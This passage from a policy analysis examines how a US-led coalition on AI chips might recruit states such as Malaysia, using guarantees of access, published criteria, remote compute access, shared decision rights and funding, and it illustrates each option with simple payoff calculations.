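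BIS presumes that Huawei's Ascend 910C breaks American export controls, so a Malaysian state project built on 910Cs would be hard to reconcile with the clause. Malaysia could still join WAICO or an inspection-based safety agreement, since neither would require it to undermine those controls.

Opposition politicians in Malaysia objected that the agreement gave away the country's independence in trade and foreign policy. Ministers replied that Malaysia would follow American measures only where it shared the concern behind them. China's commerce ministry also complained in November 2025. The promise therefore caused political trouble in Malaysia and with Beijing before it had restricted any sales.

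After signing, both governments still had to complete their own legal procedures before the agreement could take effect. Meanwhile, in February 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind Trump's tariffs did not authorise them. Malaysia had made its promise largely to reduce those tariffs, so it now has less reason to accept the agreement's obligations than when it signed. The agreement could still offer some protection against tariffs under other laws.

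The case also suggests that rewarding one kind of obligation with an unrelated benefit is risky. When a state makes a promise about chips in return for lower tariffs, a change in tariff law can weaken that promise. The ruling on tariffs would not have affected the bargain if the reward had been chips.

### Guaranteed access

A group can recruit outsiders by improving its offer as well as by pressing them, though most discussion is about how hard to press. In the earlier inequality, *q* is the chance that the group keeps its promise. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models lowered *q* for every foreign government, and the most direct way to raise it again is to guarantee the promise.

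Woodward and Rogoyski call for arrangements like those for security of supply in energy and defence, with governments negotiating advance consultation, exemptions for allies, and remedies if access stopped. They also want export packages of hardware, cloud services and models to include enforceable guarantees of continuity and fallback purchase rights.

A remedy matters because it leaves the state with something if the promise fails. If the remedy is worth *K*, joining is worth

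*qA* + (1 − *q*)*K* − *C*

Suppose access is worth *A* = 100 to a state, the obligations of joining are a burden of *C* = 30, and staying out is worth 30. If the state thinks the probability of receiving access, *q*, is 0.6, and it has no remedy if access is withheld, joining is also worth 30, so it is indifferent. A remedy worth 50 raises the value of joining to 50. If *q* falls to 0.5, the state still joins as long as the remedy is worth more than 20.

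A later government can break this promise too. Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that June 2026 was an exception, because governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown that it works. A payment that Washington controls is only as reliable as the access it replaces. Money held by a third country or chips delivered in advance would be safer.

A guarantee can also be too strong. If the group can never cut off supply, it can't punish a member that breaks the rules. The guarantee would have to protect members from a change of policy in Washington but still let the group cut off a member that commits a violation. Someone then has to decide whether a cutoff is due to a violation or a change of policy, and members will have little faith in the guarantee if Washington alone decides.

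### Published criteria

The diffusion rule let a government raise its national cap by signing an arrangement, but it described no way to move from the middle tier to the top one. In May 2025, the Carnegie Endowment recommended that any successor rule make clear that countries could move up. This would give governments more to bargain for and weaken the impression that Washington meant to exclude poorer countries permanently.

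Carnegie did not want Washington to say exactly which reforms would earn promotion, because Washington would then lose bargaining power. Woodward and Rogoyski want the criteria published. They argue that restrictions otherwise create as much uncertainty as possible and push users toward rival suppliers.

Malaysia's experience supports Woodward and Rogoyski. The country introduced permits for American chips in July 2025 and still became subject to a licence requirement sixteen months later. Without a published standard, neither Malaysia nor its neighbours could tell what would have been enough to avoid the requirement. Vague terms may win an extra concession from a government that is already negotiating, but they discourage others from making costly reforms in advance.

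Precise criteria do help smugglers. Carnegie points out that under the diffusion rule, one buyer could have set up several shell organisations and had each order up to 1,700 chips without a licence. It proposed cutting that limit to about 300 and doubling it every year for three years, to 2,400. Smugglers can get around criteria that apply to whole countries by moving elsewhere. Carnegie predicted that controls on Southeast Asia would shift smuggling to places such as India or Latin America, and the November 2026 rule already covered Brazil. Criteria based on how well a data centre guards its chips would be harder to escape by moving.

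Published criteria would also help the supplier. Four American departments (Commerce, Defense, Energy and State) can review a licence application and vote to deny it or add conditions. Carnegie warned that if they had to judge thousands of applications without a common policy, the backlog would probably halt American chip exports by accident. Applicants would then be unable to buy the chips, just as if they had been refused.

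### Remote use instead of ownership

A group could let outsiders use chips in its members' data centres without exporting them. Chips that stay in those data centres can't be smuggled, and the operator can see who is using them. The arrangement would also suit a country like Kenya, which lacks the electricity for a large data centre.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controlling hardware is not enough, because smuggling is widespread and developers such as DeepSeek have found ways to do more with less computing power. It proposes adding limits on the computing power available for training, checks on who uses advanced systems through the cloud, and restrictions on the queries those users can run. Evading all three would be much harder for an adversary than smuggling chips.

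These controls would make remote access safer to offer but less attractive to accept. Chips in a state's own data centre usually keep working if the supplier turns hostile, but the supplier can cut off remote access immediately, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026. A supplier could also read sensitive data or refuse particular uses.

The difference depends heavily on trust. Suppose a state values remote access at 80 and owning the chips at 100, and that chips it owns would still be worth 40 to it if the group broke its promise. Its outside option is again worth 30.

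| Chance that the group keeps its promise | Value of joining with owned chips | Value of joining with remote access |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90 + 4 − 30 = 64 | 72 − 30 = 42 |
| 0.6 | 60 + 16 − 30 = 46 | 48 − 30 = 18 |

States that trust the group will join whether they are offered ownership of the chips or only remote access, while states that doubt it will join only if they can own the chips. Remote access without a strong guarantee is therefore a poor offer to the governments that most need persuading.

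A mixed offer, in which the state owns enough chips to run essential public services and rents the rest, would avoid some of this. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a government could build the basic system it owns for tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. That system would be too small to train a leading model, so it would also worry the group less than a very large data centre would.

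### A share in decisions

Chatham House argues that layered controls need shared institutions, because separate national rules leave gaps. But American and Chinese companies own most of the infrastructure, so the controls last only as long as the US or Chinese government wants them to. Giving members a vote on when to suspend access would make it harder to withdraw access abruptly, and would partly answer the complaint that the group makes rules for others.

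Research on swing states suggests that such members could act as intermediaries between the United States and China. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) studies South Korea, Singapore and India, which have technical ability and ties to both powers. Tran argues that the inner workings of modern AI systems are so hard to understand that governments have to rely on audits, certificates and disclosure. The two powers can't easily verify each other's claims, so a capable state that both trust to some degree could do the checking or translate between their standards.

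Tran describes three strategies for these states. They can delay commitments and hedge, align with one side on some matters only, or act as go-betweens on rules and standards. An agreement that gave Singapore or India a role in inspections would reward the third strategy and might attract a government that would refuse to be merely a customer. Singapore has had more reason to want such a role since November, when it faced a licence requirement despite signing two American declarations.

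According to the same research, these states may hold back because they don't know which technology or set of rules will win, and an early commitment could lock them into the wrong one. An agreement that demands a clear choice takes away the benefit of waiting. Allowing members to leave on reasonable notice would lower the risk of joining. But a state could then collect its chips, leave and ignore the limits, so the right to leave would have to come with a duty to return the chips or keep them under inspection.

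Washington would mainly object to losing control. A voting member with close ties to Beijing could delay a response to smuggling or learn how inspectors detect it. The group could limit that risk by letting members vote on rules and disputes without giving them access to intelligence. Tran's cases also concern unusually capable states. Ethiopia and Laos have much less to offer as certifiers, so they would need a different reason to join.

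### Help with costs

That reason could be money, which helped to bring China and India into the ozone agreement. Pax Silica's supporters have begun to talk about funding but have delivered little. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to allocate $250 million to a Pax Silica Fund. Public records do not show how much of this Congress has provided or the department has spent, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The department also described a commitment of up to $50 million for the cargo project that begins in Panama, but the public grant listing put the programme's estimated total funding at $0.

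Even if Congress provided all of the $250 million, it would come to $10 million for each of the 25 signatories, less than Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate of the cost of a basic national system. The fund is also meant to support critical minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor supply chains, not such systems. The department hopes that private and sovereign investors will add to it.

Bean, who supports Pax Silica, says it has produced few tangible results and will be undercut if partners see no clear benefits. China's offer of 5,000 training places is also modest, at 1,000 a year for all developing countries together. So far neither side is spending enough for money to explain why states join.

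Larger payments for computing power could help a member build the capabilities that the agreement is meant to limit, and a government might take the money and then delay inspections. A fund could reduce these risks by paying in stages, after inspectors had confirmed each step, or by paying for power lines, training and evaluation instead of the largest clusters. Staged payments also protect the group better than chips do, because the group cannot easily recover chips it has delivered. But the member has to trust that the next payment will come, and it has little reason to if the fund depends on yearly votes in Congress.
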